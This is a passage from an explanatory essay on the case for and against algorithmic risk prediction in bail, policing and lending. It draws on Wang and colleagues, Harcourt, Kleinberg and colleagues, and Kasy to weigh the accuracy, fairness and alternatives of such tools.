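*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites a study by Fishbane and colleagues in which simple reminders reduced missed court dates. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss a hearing. A court that used one of the better tools to choose 200 people to jail would prevent about 85 missed hearings and jail about 115 people needlessly. If reminders prevented one missed hearing in five, the court would prevent 40 without jailing anybody.

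A risk score does not show what kind of help a person needs. Two defendants may both have a 40% chance of missing court, one because he forgets dates and the other because she cannot take time off work. A text reminder would help him, but she needs a hearing at a different time. To learn which responses work, researchers have to study their effects, which usually takes more than a model of past cases. Narayanan recommends a paper by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) as an overview of research on such problems.

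The court's response to a prediction can also change the predicted outcome. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make people more likely to reoffend. Green notes that pretrial detention makes a conviction more likely and reduces future employment. Green also cites research in which detention prevented crime in the short term but increased it later, with no net effect.

Wang and colleagues argue that prediction takes the place of help because it suits a policy of locking people up better than one of rehabilitating them. There is little evidence for this claim. A court can use a score and also remind defendants of their court dates, and Narayanan admits it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

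A score can also direct help to people who need it. Green cites a 2018 paper by Barabas and colleagues in favor of using algorithms to target supportive responses to risk instead of punitive ones. But when help is cheap, a court may do better by offering it to everyone than by paying for more accurate predictions of who needs it. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, expanding access to a program does more good than improving its targeting.

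### When profiling increases crime

Concentrating enforcement on high-risk groups can increase total crime, as the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007). Suppose the police watch two groups equally, and the first commits 100 offenses a year while the second commits 60. The police then move some officers from the second group to the first. The result depends on how strongly each group responds:

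| | Group watched more | Group watched less | Total offenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| If the first group responds more | 80 | 63 | 143 |
| If the second group responds more | 95 | 72 | 167 |

Total crime rises if the group the police watch less commits more extra offenses than the police prevent in the other group. Harcourt thought this could well happen, because people in a high-offending group may have fewer lawful ways to earn a living and so may respond less to the threat of arrest. But the police would have to measure how both groups respond to know whether this is true.

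The argument is mainly about deterrence, so it applies more directly to sentencing than to bail, where detention prevents crime by confining people. If courts gave longer sentences to high-risk groups and shorter ones to low-risk groups, they might deter the high-risk groups only slightly more and the low-risk groups much less.

### The general case against prediction

Wang and colleagues make the broadest case against basing these decisions on prediction. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples of such systems, and examined eight closely, including COMPAS and the lender Upstart.

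They describe seven recurring flaws, including mismeasured outcomes and unequal errors. Another is that developers often build a tool with data from one place and officials use it in another. In some places that use the PSA, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the data used to build the tool, so it greatly overstates the risk there.

People can also adapt their behavior to a score. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal", and most could guess which answer is safer. Borrowers open store credit cards to raise their scores, which does not make them more likely to repay.

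Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show how their systems avoid these flaws. In the abstract of the 2024 version, they say only that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

The main weakness of this argument is that its standard for a tool is the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that the makers promised. A tool can fall short of that standard and still be better than the judges who use it. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied, about 90% of judges did worse than the score.

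Wang and colleagues accept that the legitimacy of using prediction depends partly on the alternatives. One alternative they recommend is sorting people into a few simple categories that anyone can understand, as the United States did when it offered scarce COVID-19 vaccines first to groups such as health workers and older people. Another is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt it would suit bail.

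Instead of predicting each defendant's risk, a court could decide by category, for example by releasing everyone charged with a misdemeanor. Defendants would know whether the rule covered them, and voters could debate it. But the rule would treat people with very different risks alike and still judge them partly by an unproven accusation.

### Do people predict more openly?

A judge deciding whether a defendant will return to court must make a prediction, with or without a score. Abandoning the score may only make that prediction harder to examine.

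Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (2019) that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. People accused of discrimination may lie or not know why they made a decision. With an algorithm, an investigator can check which outcome the developers chose to predict, which data they used and what they left out. The investigator can also change one fact and run the score again, for example by giving Ruth a Northside address. Nobody can reliably do that with a loan officer, who may remember the first application or invent a reason for the difference.

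These benefits depend on developers keeping their data and records and letting investigators see them. With COMPAS, for example, outsiders could test the scores but not inspect the formula. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without rules requiring such records and access, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They call it naive, even dangerous, to equate "algorithmic" with "objective".

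Researchers can also detect discrimination by judges, as Arnold, Dobbie and Hull did in New York. But their method relied on a court that assigned cases to judges almost at random, and it showed average gaps, not the reasons for a particular decision.

Detection also helps only if someone can act on the result, and the 2026 credit rule has made that harder when there is no evidence of intent to discriminate.

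Scores can also support release. Kleinberg and colleagues point to the New York simulation, in which a court could jail far fewer people without increasing crime. Black and Hispanic people would benefit most, since they make up nine in ten people in jail. But officials would have to choose to use the model that way, and a court can release more people without using a score.

### Can lenders do without a forecast?

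Kleinberg and colleagues ask how a mortgage lender could judge risk without information about income, assets or past repayment. A lender can lend without judging risk if somebody else bears the loss, as the government did with emergency business loans during the pandemic. Otherwise, competition makes it difficult to lend that way.

Suppose Ruth's bank stopped predicting and lent to all 2,000 applicants on the same terms. It would lose $50,000. To break even, it would have to raise its charge from $300 to about $330 for each borrower who repaid. But a rival that looked at payment histories could offer reliable borrowers the same loan for about $190 and still break even. If those borrowers all left, the first bank would have to charge the rest about $915.

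Moral considerations also make the case against prediction weaker in lending than in criminal justice. Wang and colleagues would demand a stronger justification from a government than from a private company, and for decisions that impose a burden, such as jail, than for those that grant an opportunity. They also consider how serious the consequences are and whether people can go elsewhere. Leon, for example, cannot choose another court. The moral difference between lending and criminal justice is smaller when someone loses a home because a lender refused them.

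Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence that COMPAS has six of the seven flaws they describe. For Upstart's lending model, they found concrete evidence of only one, the limited accuracy of its predictions, and partial or indirect evidence of the other six. They caution that this difference may reflect secrecy or a lack of research rather than a better system.

The argument for offering help also applies to lending. Different repayment options can change how many borrowers default, but a model that predicts default under one standard plan cannot show which plan would suit a particular borrower. A bank might lend safely to someone with irregular earnings if payments varied with income.

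Kasy's objection applies particularly well to lending because it concerns whose interests a definition of bias serves. One common test of bias compares how often approved borrowers from two groups repay. If approved Black borrowers repay more often than white ones, the bank could probably make more money by approving more Black applicants. If the rates are equal, the bank passes. Kasy points out that this test detects missed profit, not harm to the people refused.

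Kasy gives the example of an employer whose algorithm rejects workers it predicts will have children or care for older relatives, since they may be less available outside normal hours. An economist sees no discrimination, because the decisions maximize profit. A bank could also refuse loans to people with little wealth without discriminating by that standard, and leave wealth as unequally distributed as before.

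This criticism applies to some definitions of fairness more than others. Demographic parity ignores repayment. Kasy shows that the conflict between profit and the leading fairness criteria disappears as a lender gets closer to maximizing profit with perfect information, but real lenders are far from that point. In Hardt and colleagues' credit data, equalized odds cost the lender about a fifth of its maximum profit.

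Kasy's alternative, judging a lending rule by its effect on people's welfare, would still require prediction. The bank would have to estimate how much better or worse off the loan would make Ruth, which is harder to learn from past records than whether she would repay it.
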